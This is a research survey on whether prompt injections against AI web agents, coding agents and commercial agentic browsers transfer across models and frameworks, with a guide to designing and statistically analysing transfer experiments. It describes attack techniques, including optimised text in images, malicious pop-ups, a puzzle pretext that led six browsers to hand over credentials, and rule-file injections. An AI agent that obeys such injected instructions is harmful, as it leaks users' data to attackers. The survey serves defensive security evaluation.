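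Making a model produce an exact command is much harder. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The altered image had to make the model call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments while the user asked an unrelated question about a document. Wu and colleagues' CLIP method never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the alteration. A stronger version, optimised on three small open models, also never succeeded, even though two of those models were from the Qwen family and one target was a larger Qwen model. The paper gives no success rates for the three small models, so the attack may have failed partly because the original optimisation did not work well. A third method reached a 10% success rate on Gemini and zero on the other five models.

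They suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the difference. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible answers of 20 tokens. Choosing which of a dozen listed products to click is closer to classification, which may be why a few of the images in *MIRAGE* and in Han and colleagues' study did transfer between families.

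### Legible words optimised by queries

Chen and colleagues had much more success by adding one line of legible text to the top of the image. The line contains the output the attacker wants and an instruction to start the answer with it, rather than an argument for doing a new task. An attacking model writes 32 versions, a judge scores the target's responses, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round, for up to 50 rounds. The attacker only needs to query the target and doesn't need its weights.

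The attack produced the exact tool call in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then tested two kinds of transfer. In one, they showed the images optimised on Claude to the other two models. In the other, they kept the same model but put the optimised text on a different document, with a different question from the user. The last column shows a baseline from the same study, a single unoptimised wording of the same kind.

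| Target | Optimised on the target | Optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 | Optimised on the target, new document | Not optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 39% | 56% | 32% |

On GPT-5.5, text optimised on Claude worked about three times as often as the unoptimised wording, so some of the benefit of optimisation carried over. On Gemini, it worked only slightly more often, so most of the apparent transfer could come from the basic trick, which worked there without optimisation.

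The paper also reports that 43% of the injections that worked on Claude worked on GPT-5.5, and that 46% worked on Gemini. These percentages are actually the transferred ASR divided by the ASR of a direct attack on the target (20/47 and 39/85). For GPT-5.5, the figure could also be the transfer rate, because Claude and GPT-5.5 have the same ASR. But if all 39 successes on Gemini came from the 47 injections that had worked on Claude, the transfer rate for Gemini would be 39/47, or 83%, not 46%.

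Visible pop-ups have also transferred well. Zhang and colleagues optimised pages against Qwen3-VL-8B, then took those that had compromised it in at least two of three runs and tested them on agents running Gemma and Muse models. The pages compromised these agents in more than 80% of runs, whatever the defence. Because the test left out pages that had failed on Qwen, this transfer rate can't be compared with the ASRs in the table above.

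Attacks that use legible text also depend on how the text is rendered, much more on some models than on others. Halving the image's resolution and then scaling it back up cut the ASR from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 25% on Claude and from 85% to 57% on Gemini. When the text was at its lowest contrast and hard to see, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude but still worked 77% of the time on Gemini. An attacker who tested only on Gemini could easily choose a text size or colour that fails on the other two.

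Chen and colleagues placed every image in the user's own message. They expect the attack to be weaker against the web agents that instead receive screenshots as the result of a tool call, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages.

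## Actions, agent software and commercial browsers

A model that follows an injection only produces a command. The agent's software still has to turn that command into a click, a typed password or an uploaded file. An attack can therefore fail to transfer between two agents even when both models follow it.

### Obeying without finishing

Suppose an injection tells an agent to change the email address on the user's account. A screenshot-only agent might click just beside the Save button. A hybrid agent might not find the button in its element list, because the framework doesn't recognise the way it's coded as clickable. If the attack also involves uploading a file, an agent with no upload tool can't finish it. Other runs end because the agent reaches its step limit, or because the software asks the user to confirm the change and the user says no.

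All of these lower the ASR, but only the confirmation prompt is meant to protect the user. The other obstacles disappear as developers improve their agents.

Weak agents may fail before they reach the injection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays the Price?* with StakeBench, their benchmark of attacks on shopping agents. With an agent in Browser Use, an attack that swapped the product it bought succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's homepage and 97.2% when it started at the injected text. If the agent followed the injection equally often once it reached it, then it reached the injection in about 73% of the runs from the homepage.

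A strict success criterion can also miss agents that partly follow an attack. One StakeBench attack tells the agent to place three separate orders for the same item, and it counts as a failure if the agent places only two. The hybrid agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on the longer VPI-Bench attacks almost never completed one. It submitted the attacker's form in at least 106 of 108 runs but almost always failed to delete or edit the file in Google Drive.

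Low completion rates are sometimes due to a weak attack. *WASP* attributed its low rates to the agents' incompetence, but Syros and colleagues pursued some of the same attacker goals with tailored injections and completed them in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed template. The agents could evidently do what the attacker wanted. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* points out that WASP's default title for the malicious issue, "A note from a gentleman thief", was conspicuous and unrelated to the text below it.

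According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet continues on its own once the user starts it. Even if both agents obey the same injection, the attack could therefore stop at an approval prompt in ChatGPT Agent but run to completion in Comet.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, added a confirmation prompt to the open-source browser BrowserOS. Their software records which website each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different site. This cut leaks in their benchmark to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. However, the benchmark doesn't count transfers that the user approves as leaks, so it doesn't measure how well the prompt protects people who approve without reading.

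### Three measures of progress

AdaptiveVPI records how far each attack gets, using three measures:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types into the login form or grants the permission.

Download attacks have no second page, so they count only towards Compromise. For login and permission attacks, each measure requires the one before it, so the runs fall into four groups. The table shows where the 360 login and permission runs ended for each undefended Qwen3-VL-8B agent.

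| Where the run ended | Hybrid | Screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the attacker's page | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Reached it but did not interact | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| Interacted but did not finish | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Finished | 83.9% | 93.3% |

The hybrid agent always clicked through the pop-up, and all its failures came afterwards. The screenshot-only agent sometimes failed at the pop-up but always finished once it got past that step. To improve the attack, an attacker would need to change the second page for the hybrid agent and the pop-up for the screenshot-only agent.

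These measures show where an attack stopped, but not why. An agent that goes back to the previous page counts as not interacting, though it may have refused. So does an agent that runs out of steps on arrival, even if it was about to obey. When Zhang and colleagues added worked examples of cautious reasoning to the screenshot-only agent's prompt, 19.4% of runs ended after an interaction but before completion. Many of these runs were probably refusals, because the examples showed an agent refusing to enter login details.

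The measures are more informative when a defence logs its own alarms. With the screenshot detector SnapGuard, the screenshot-only agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of login and permission runs but never interacted with it, because the detector raised an alarm as soon as the page appeared. All the successful attacks were therefore downloads, so the overall ASR of 24.3% works out at about 73% for downloads.

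Other benchmarks use fewer stages. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP has an intermediate rate, which counts agents diverted at any point, and an end-to-end rate, which counts those that complete the attacker's task. A language model judges the intermediate rate from the agent's reasoning and actions. AdaptiveVPI uses only page addresses, actions and server logs, so it avoids judging errors, but it measures harm only approximately. For example, it counts typing any text into the fake login form as Compromise, even if the text isn't the user's real password.

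### From Qwen to Gemma and Muse

Zhang and colleagues used the same measures in their transfer test. They took the optimised pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and showed them to Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B agents. Between 133 and 180 pages qualified for each defence, and the new agents used the same defence as the original agent. The table averages the results over all the defences.

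| Agent | Reached the page | Interacted | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid** | | | |
| Qwen (source) | 100.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma | 96.7% | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| Muse | 96.4% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| **Screenshot-only** | | | |
| Qwen (source) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemma | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Muse | 87.0% | 86.5% | 83.9% |

(Compromise can be higher than the other two because it includes downloads.)

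Dividing each target's Compromise rate by Qwen's gives corrected transfer rates between 85% and 98%. Qwen's rates appear to come from the same runs that were used to select the pages, because where all 180 pages qualified, its rate is identical to the one in the main evaluation. Qwen's rates would therefore include any lucky successes, so the true transfer rates are probably slightly higher.

Gemma was harder to hijack than Muse as a hybrid agent but easier as a screenshot-only agent, so a ranking from one interface would be wrong for the other. Gemma's advantage as a hybrid agent came almost entirely after it had reached the attacker's page, where about one run in six stopped. As a screenshot-only agent, it always went on to interact with the page. The hybrid agent's shorter step limit or the different layout of its login page might explain this difference.

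Muse's lower attack success rate as a screenshot-only agent comes mostly from one of the six pop-ups, which offers a browser extension. This pop-up succeeded in 33.3% of Muse's runs and 68.1% of Gemma's, and it accounted for 69% of the failed attacks on the two agents combined. Assuming each pop-up appeared on a sixth of the pages, the other five succeeded about 94% of the time on Muse and 97% on Gemma, which narrows the gap between the two models from eight points to three.

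Muse usually responded to the extension pop-up by pressing a key, which was its first action in 65 of 87 runs on the original, unoptimised pages with no defence. The attack needs a click on the button, so if Muse was trying to accept the offer, it obeyed the injection but failed to carry it out. In that case, a small change to the model or the page, such as making the button respond to the Enter key, could turn these failures into successful attacks.

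The paper doesn't report which key Muse pressed, though, and pressing Escape would usually dismiss the pop-up. Muse's results as a hybrid agent support the first explanation. If a sixth of those pages also had the extension pop-up, it must have worked at least 68% of the time for Muse to reach 94.7% overall. The same model therefore seems to accept the extension when it can choose the button from a list. This evidence is only indirect, because the wording differed between the two sets of pages.

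The high transfer rates are also weak evidence of what the optimisation contributed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the unoptimised pop-ups worked on Gemma or Muse, and on an undefended Qwen they already worked about 90% of the time. SnapGuard is a better test because the original pages rarely got past it. For pages optimised to evade it on Qwen, adding the detector changed the success rates on Gemma and Muse by no more than 0.2 percentage points. This is expected because SnapGuard inspects the screenshot, not the model's behaviour, so changing the model makes little difference to whether a page gets past it.

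The worked examples, in contrast, depend on how the model uses them. Even on pages optimised against this defence, they cut the Compromise rate for Muse as a screenshot-only agent from 97.7% to 82.7%.

### Two models in two frameworks

StakeBench makes it possible to compare frameworks as well as models. It ran 264 attacks three times each on four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. The agents combined GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash with Browser Use, which uses a single control loop, or NanoBrowser, a browser extension with separate planning and navigation modules. Each run could take up to 100 steps. The table covers only the 1,872 runs that used indirect injections, mostly in product reviews. The other runs put the attack in the user's own request.

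| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Effect of switching to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% | +26.9 points |
| Browser Use | 53.0% | 53.8% | +0.9 points |
| Effect of switching to Browser Use | +11.3 points | −14.7 points | |

NanoBrowser is safer than Browser Use with GPT-5 but less safe with Gemini. These opposite effects nearly cancel when averaged over the two models, leaving the frameworks less than two points apart. The model's effect depends just as much on the framework. A GPT-5 judge scored the runs and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of attack outcomes, so its errors could explain part of the 11-point difference but probably not the whole reversal.

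Browser Use may also have a lower ASR with Gemini partly because it is less reliable. With Gemini, it behaved erratically in 28.9% of runs, for example by looping between pages, compared with 9.8% for NanoBrowser. It also failed the user's task more often (45.3% against 37.0%). On a sample of tasks run with and without attacks, the attacks raised its rate of erratic behaviour by 15 percentage points. An injection can therefore disrupt an agent without benefiting the attacker, and ASR does not distinguish this from resistance.

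The difference between frameworks also depends on the attacker's goal. When the injection promoted another product of the same type, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs in Browser Use and 79.2% in NanoBrowser. When the goal was unrelated to buying, the rates were 5.6% and 27.8%. A test that used only product promotion would have missed most of NanoBrowser's extra vulnerability.

*ClawSafety* (2026) found a similar pattern in general-purpose agents that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks. The overall ASR ranged from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 48.6% in Nanobot. Injections in add-on skills succeeded more often than those in emails in OpenClaw (55.0% against 45.0%), but less often in Nanobot (50.0% against 62.5%). Injections in web pages succeeded 20.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 20.8% in NemoClaw and, judging by the overall rate, about 33% in Nanobot.

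StakeBench left each agent's prompts, page processing and actions at their defaults, so switching frameworks changed all of these at once and may have changed the page representation too. It also reports success rates rather than which injections worked in both frameworks. For Gemini, the rates imply that between 33% and 79% of the injections that succeeded in NanoBrowser would also succeed in Browser Use. For GPT-5, the share could be anywhere from none to all.

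The clearest test of unchanged injections in a new framework comes from coding agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) developed its injections in the OpenHands framework and reused them in other frameworks running the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. In one of these, Pi Coding Agent, the injections succeeded 91% to 98% of the time across five software packages on the higher of the paper's two measures, and 46% to 93% on the lower. Coding agents load rule files as project instructions, so these injections had more authority than a product review would have in a web agent. The study also found that more capable models were more vulnerable when the framework stayed the same.

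### Seven commercial browsers

Outsiders usually can't change a commercial browser's model or framework separately, but they can test what the whole product reads and does. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products this way at the University of Washington in January and February 2026.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. If an attacker's page embeds a bank's page, the attacker's code can't read the bank's page. But an agent that sees both pages could copy text from one to the other. The table shows which products had the abilities needed for such an attack, and two results relevant to injections.

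| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads hidden elements | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Yes | With permission | With permission |
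| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The four products in the top rows are usually described as affected, but the evidence for them differs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full attack only on Atlas, where an embedded page stole content from the page around it, and the surrounding page could also steal content from the embedded one. They found no injection that worked on the other three, which had the abilities the attack requires, but they were not trying to develop sophisticated injections.

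The last column comes from a test unusually favorable to the attacker, in which the user told the agent to do what the page said. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini still refused, and one response cited security rules against following instructions in web content.

The study also shows that a single product can use several page representations. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read hidden elements in the main page, but they seemed to receive embedded pages from other sites only as images. Text below the visible part of an embedded page didn't reach them. A hidden injection could therefore reach Claude for Chrome from the main page but not from an embedded advertisement.

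It is often unclear whether a product can't do something or declines to. In Firefox, the model clearly can't read embedded pages, because the browser shows the user the exact prompt it sends and that prompt doesn't include them. Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included embedded text in early tests and later stopped, which suggests that the limit came from the model's behaviour. Better wording might therefore overcome the limit in Atlas, but it would not in Firefox.

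An agent's abilities also determine how much harm an injection can do if the agent obeys it. Claude for Chrome was the only product that would run new code inside a page, including embedded pages from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this with a direct user request to the agent, without an injection.

The companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. According to a June 2026 article from the University of Washington, the researchers had useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. According to the paper, OpenAI declined because the report lacked a complete prompt-injection attack.

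Wang, Chen and colleagues later found leaks between websites in all five agentic browsers and with all six models they tested. Some leaks happened with no attacker present, for instance when an agent summarised everything on a page, including an embedded page from another site. A leak during an attack may therefore not be caused by the injection, so a test needs runs without an injection for comparison.

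### One pretext, six products

LayerX, a browser-security company, tested the same attack on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a malicious page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which taught the agent that normal rules didn't apply. The last step told the agent to copy login credentials, which were harmless test data, from the user's work repository on GitHub. All six agents copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker.

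The result is good evidence that one idea can work on many products, including products from companies that train their own models. It also shows that a failed simple attack proves little about a product's security. Claude for Chrome refused to follow the page's instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, but within weeks of that test, on 26 January 2026, LayerX reported a successful attack to Anthropic. Claude for Chrome may have been updated between the two tests, but the difference in approach more likely explains the different results.

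In LayerX's test, however, the user helped the attacker by asking the agent to play a game whose instructions were on the page. That request gives the agent a reason to follow the page's instructions, which a request to compare kettles would not. LayerX doesn't report the number of attempts, so each product may have failed every time or only once. It also doesn't name the models. Some of the smaller products might use the same one, which would make the six products fewer than six independent tests.

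The test also can't show which component was responsible. The model may have accepted the game's logic, the framework may have failed to mark the page's text as untrusted, or the browser may have given the agent too much access to logged-in accounts. LayerX blames the agents' trust in their context, but it recommends asking the user before an agent reads private data, which could stop the theft even if the model were fooled.

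LayerX lists the problem as fixed only in OpenAI's Atlas. It says that Perplexity closed the report without acting, that Anthropic's patch failed, and that Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, repeated LayerX's account and was still seeking comment from the companies. LayerX doesn't describe OpenAI's fix, so it is unclear whether the weakness was in the model or the software around it.

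Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft from agentic browsers but left out the product names because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Other researchers therefore can't rerun the attacks on the same products to see whether they still work, or check whether LayerX tested any of those products.

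## How to design a transfer experiment

Two agents can differ in their model, how they read a page and how they click. An experiment that varied these separately could show which difference stops an injection from transferring. Nobody has yet run a full experiment of this kind on web agents, but the methods exist.

The most relevant official guidance is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends writing attacks for the model under test, reporting results separately for each attacker's goal, and attempting each attack repeatedly. More general guidance is less useful. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document for AI evaluations, leaves out both adversarial testing and agent evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces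 a NIST draft that covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks.

### Eight agents

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. Two models, two page representations and two ways of clicking make eight agents, all in the same framework. Each model runs in these four versions:

| | Clicks by element number | Clicks by coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the accessibility tree | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
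| Reads a screenshot | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |

Most real agents resemble 1 or 4, so comparing them mixes the effect of how an agent reads the page with the effect of how it clicks. Including agents 2 and 3 separates these effects. To build them, the framework lists each element's number and screen position in the tree and draws a numbered box around each clickable element in the screenshot. Agents 1 and 2 then receive the same text, agents 3 and 4 receive the same image, and the agents in each pair differ only in the kind of click they may use. The tree should cover only the visible part of the page, or it will contain text that the screenshot agents have to scroll to find.

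Changing each setting once on one agent would take fewer runs, but it would miss effects that depend on the other settings. In StakeBench, for example, the framework that was safer with GPT-5 was less safe with Gemini. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals among 432 configurations of a coding agent tested on scientific tasks. Extra running time improved the largest model's scores but lowered those of the two smaller models.

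The full grid still allows comparisons that change one thing at a time. Researchers can try agent 1's injections on agent 3 to test the effect of reading, on agent 2 to test the effect of clicking, and on the agent that differs from agent 1 only in its model to test the effect of the model. The rest of the grid shows whether each effect holds under other settings.

### Making the injections

Each of the eight agents serves as the source in turn. An automated attacker writes injections against it on cloned websites, with a harmless goal such as opening a test page and pressing a button. The attacker uses the same method, practice tasks and number of queries for every source.

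Without such a rule, effort tends to be uneven. Participants in the Gray Swan competition chose their own targets, and Dziemian and colleagues counted about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. Automated searches can also be uneven if they stop as soon as an injection works, as one method tested by Hofer and colleagues did. Such a search uses few queries on an easy agent and many on a hard one, so the hard agent's injections might transfer better only because they went through more revisions. It is fairer to use the full query budget on every source agent and keep the same number of injections from each, for example the best 60, even if some of them rarely work.

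Random variation can also mislead the search. Suppose 100 candidate injections each have a 30% chance of working. If the attacker tries each one once, about 30 will succeed and look perfect. If the attacker tries each one six times, only about one will succeed at least five times. Hofer and colleagues averaged scores over several trials during the search, then ran each finished injection six more times. Only those later runs should count towards the rerun rate.

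The search may also get less reliable feedback on some agents than on others, even with the same number of queries. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to score candidates, and its predictions were right 85.9% of the time for GPT-5 but only 53.1% for Qwen3-4B.

Once the search ends, the researchers freeze the texts, because even light editing can change the result. When Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to 20% of the text in their calendar injections to match the user's task, successes across six models rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. An experiment that adapts the text for each target measures how well the attack's idea transfers rather than its exact wording.

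The injection must also stay in the same position on the page. When the user's request didn't say where to look, injections on TRAP's copy of LinkedIn worked 4% of the time in a random post and 52% of the time in the profile's "About" section.

Finally, the test should use websites and tasks that played no part in the search. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the office tasks in AgentDojo, and tested them on the rest. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. By contrast, in tests with GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' reusable injections worked on new combinations of tasks in familiar settings but never in the travel setting, which had been kept out of the search. They would have missed this failure if they had held out only tasks.

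### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a success or failure.

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Save the model's exact input and check that it contains the injection | Treating an injection that never arrived as one the model resisted |
| Ask the model to copy the injected text from the screenshot | Treating unreadable text as resistance |
| Run the user's task without an injection | Treating an agent that can't use the site as a secure one |
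| Ask the agent openly to carry out the attacker's goal | Treating inability as refusal |
| Replace the injection with harmless text of the same length | Blaming the attack for the effect of extra text |
| Run the injection on its source again | Treating an unreliable injection as one that doesn't transfer |
| Attack the target directly | Treating a target that resists everything as proof that transfer fails |

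Researchers should save the final request sent to the model, after the framework has shortened the text or resized the image. TRAP recorded the accessibility tree and a screenshot at every step, but a framework can change either one before the model receives it. If the agent reads the accessibility tree, a text search of the saved request shows whether the injection reached the model. For an agent that reads screenshots, researchers need to check that the injection is inside the image and then test whether the model can read it.

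The test of whether the agent can read the injected sentence should take place in a separate conversation, because asking the agent to copy a suspicious sentence could change what it does next. The test should use the exact image from the run. If the model copies 95% of the words correctly in one representation and 40% in another, comparing the two is weak evidence about obedience.

The experiment should compare the injection with a harmless text that has the same shape, position and button. Some agents may press any button they find in a review, and any long block of text may distract them from the user's task. In TRAP, agents reached the 35-step limit in 639 of 3,780 runs after encountering an injection. Without a harmless version, it is unclear how many of those runs the attack itself derailed.

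A second comparison is useful for automatically optimised strings. Hofer and colleagues surrounded the attacker's goal with random characters, matching the optimised version's length in tokens. This separates the benefit of the optimisation from that of the plain instruction.

AgentDojo already includes the check in which the user requests the attacker's goal.

The success rate of direct attacks on the target is an approximate upper limit for transfer. If injections developed against another agent work 20% of the time and direct attacks work 22% of the time, the attacker loses little by not having access to the target. But transferred injections can do better than direct ones if the target gives too little feedback to guide the search for attacks. For example, Yin and colleagues could train an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra only by starting with weaker models.

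### Scoring and settings

A program can check whether the test page opened and whether the agent pressed the button. AgentDojo's checks similarly inspect the state of the software after each run. Such checks are better than asking a language model whether the attack succeeded, because that model's errors can change the apparent difference between agents.

A judge's false alarms can distort a comparison between models. The judge used by Hofer and colleagues caught every successful attack but also flagged many failed attacks as successful. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it would report success rates of about 98% on Qwen3-4B and 20% on GPT-5, when the true rates in those data were about 51% and 6%. A ninefold difference between the models would look like a fivefold one. Hofer and colleagues used the judge to guide the search from the agent's first response and used AgentDojo's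 checks for final scoring, so these errors don't apply to their final scores.

Some attack goals, such as giving the user a false summary, leave no trace in the browser. For these goals, people have to read the answers, as Khodayari and colleagues did, or check a sample of the judge's decisions for every agent, because the judge's accuracy may differ between agents.

The exact model version, reasoning setting, temperature (which controls how random the output is), framework version and browser window size should stay fixed. In the Gray Swan competition, most models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it. Dziemian and colleagues tested Kimi K2 on the same attacks with and without reasoning, and the attack success rate was 30% with it and 35% without. Differences in success rates between models may therefore partly reflect their reasoning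 settings.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Doing so can change the average result and exaggerate differences between cases. For example, an injection with a 51% chance of success could always work at temperature zero, while one with a 49% chance could never work. TRAP set the temperature to zero, and some cases still changed from one run to the next.

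Researchers should also run the agents in random order. If they tested all the tree agents in March and all the screenshot agents in April, an unannounced model update could look like an effect of the page representation.

### Comparing the same injection on two agents

The simplest analysis compares each injection's result on two agents that differ in one setting. Suppose 100 injections gave these results:

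| | Worked on screenshot agent | Failed on screenshot agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on tree agent | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Failed on tree agent | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The success rates are 30% and 20%. The 80 injections with the same result on both agents say nothing about which agent is more vulnerable, so the comparison depends on the 15 that worked only on the tree agent and the 5 that worked only on the screenshot agent. McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily arise by chance. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

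z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios. The traditional exact version was too conservative, as its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7% when the target was 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which was more sensitive and had a false-positive rate that never exceeded 5%.

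The necessary number of pairs depends on D, the share of injections with different results on the two agents, and d, the difference between the success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level,

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

Here D is 0.20 and d is 0.10, so the experiment needs 155 pairs, or 310 runs. If each agent faced different injections, it would need 291 runs per agent, or 582 in total, by the formula for two separate groups in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. A common variant of the formula gives about 293 per agent. Pairing therefore nearly halves the number of runs.

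The paired design needs a smaller sample because the two agents' successes overlap. If the results were unrelated, 38% of the injections would succeed against only one agent, and the design would need about 296 pairs. A researcher who doesn't know the overlap should estimate it in a small pilot.

Showing that two agents are equally vulnerable takes more data than showing that they differ. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. If 20% of pairs again have mixed results and there is no true difference, showing with 80% power that two agents' rates lie within five percentage points of each other would take about 685 pairs.

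The same paper also compares two samples from one unchanged model, so any apparent difference must be noise. A transfer experiment can make the same comparison by running each source agent twice on its own injections.

### Why 630 runs can be worth 143

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar their results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With m cases per task, the design effect is

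design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

TRAP has 35 injection templates for each of 18 tasks. If the correlation between outcomes on the same task (ρ) were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.4, and each model's 630 runs would provide about as much information as 143 independent runs. Korgul and colleagues report a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points for GPT-5's ASR, calculated as if all 630 runs were independent. Accounting for the clustering by task would increase it to about 5.5 points.

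The value 0.1 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.2. TRAP's could be higher because its tasks differ so much. Clustering can have a large effect in language-model tests too. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that accounted for clustering was three times the usual one.

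Writing more templates for the same tasks wouldn't help much. With 18 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of templates would give no more precision than 180 independent runs. Using more tasks with fewer injections each would help more. The next table shows how many pairs the earlier comparison would need, assuming the differences between agents have the same correlation.

| Injections per task | Design effect | Pairs | Tasks |
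|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.4 | 682 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 217 | 44 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 155 | 155 |

Results also cluster by injection, because a strong injection tends to work on many tasks. If each injection appears on five tasks, each task has five injections, and the correlations within tasks and within injections are both 0.1, the design effect is about 1.8. The comparison then needs about 279 pairs. A practical plan would use 60 test tasks and 60 injections from each source, with each injection on five tasks, which gives 300 cases per source.

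Running all eight sets of injections on all eight agents would take 300 × 8 × 8 = 19,200 runs. Repeating the runs on each source would add 2,400. The experiment would be large but realistic, since Wiedmann and colleagues released 18,240 agent runs.

Adjusting for clusters is necessary only if the results are meant to apply to other tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider set of questions it represents. TRAP's 630 cases can measure GPT-5's vulnerability on its 18 tasks quite precisely, but they are much less informative about web browsing in general.

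### The source-by-target interaction

A drop in success on a new agent can have two quite different causes. The following invented studies have the same result in their first row:

| | Run on tree agent | Run on screenshot agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | |
| Made on tree agent | 80% | 50% |
| Made on screenshot agent | 50% | 20% |
| **Study 2** | | |
| Made on tree agent | 80% | 50% |
| Made on screenshot agent | 50% | 80% |

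In both studies, the success rate of injections made on the tree agent drops by 30 percentage points when they are used on the screenshot agent. In study 1, this is because the screenshot agent is harder to hijack. Even injections made on the screenshot agent work more often on the tree agent. In study 2, each set of injections works best on the agent it was made for, so only study 2 shows that injections fit a particular representation.

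The source-by-target interaction measures this fit. It compares the two rows by how much the odds of success change when the target changes. In study 1, switching the target from the tree agent to the screenshot agent divides the odds by four in both rows, so there is no interaction. In study 2, the same switch divides the odds by four in the first row and multiplies them by four in the second, so the two changes differ by a factor of 16. An experiment with only one source agent would have only the first row, which shows the same change in both studies, so it couldn't distinguish them.

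A logistic model estimates the interaction while allowing for strong injections and easy tasks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + α_s + β_t + γ_st + u_i + v_k

Here p is the chance that injection i, made on source s, works on target t during task k. The overall level is μ, α_s is the average strength of injections from that source, β_t is the target's general vulnerability, and γ_st is the interaction between source and target. The last two terms in the equation are random effects for injection and task. They treat the injections and tasks as samples from larger groups and estimate how much each varies. If each injection runs several times on the same agent, the model also needs a random effect for that pairing of injection and agent, or it will treat the repeats as independent evidence.

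NIST applied statistical models of this type to ordinary benchmark results from 22 language models. The estimates were more precise than simple averages but relied on more assumptions about the data.

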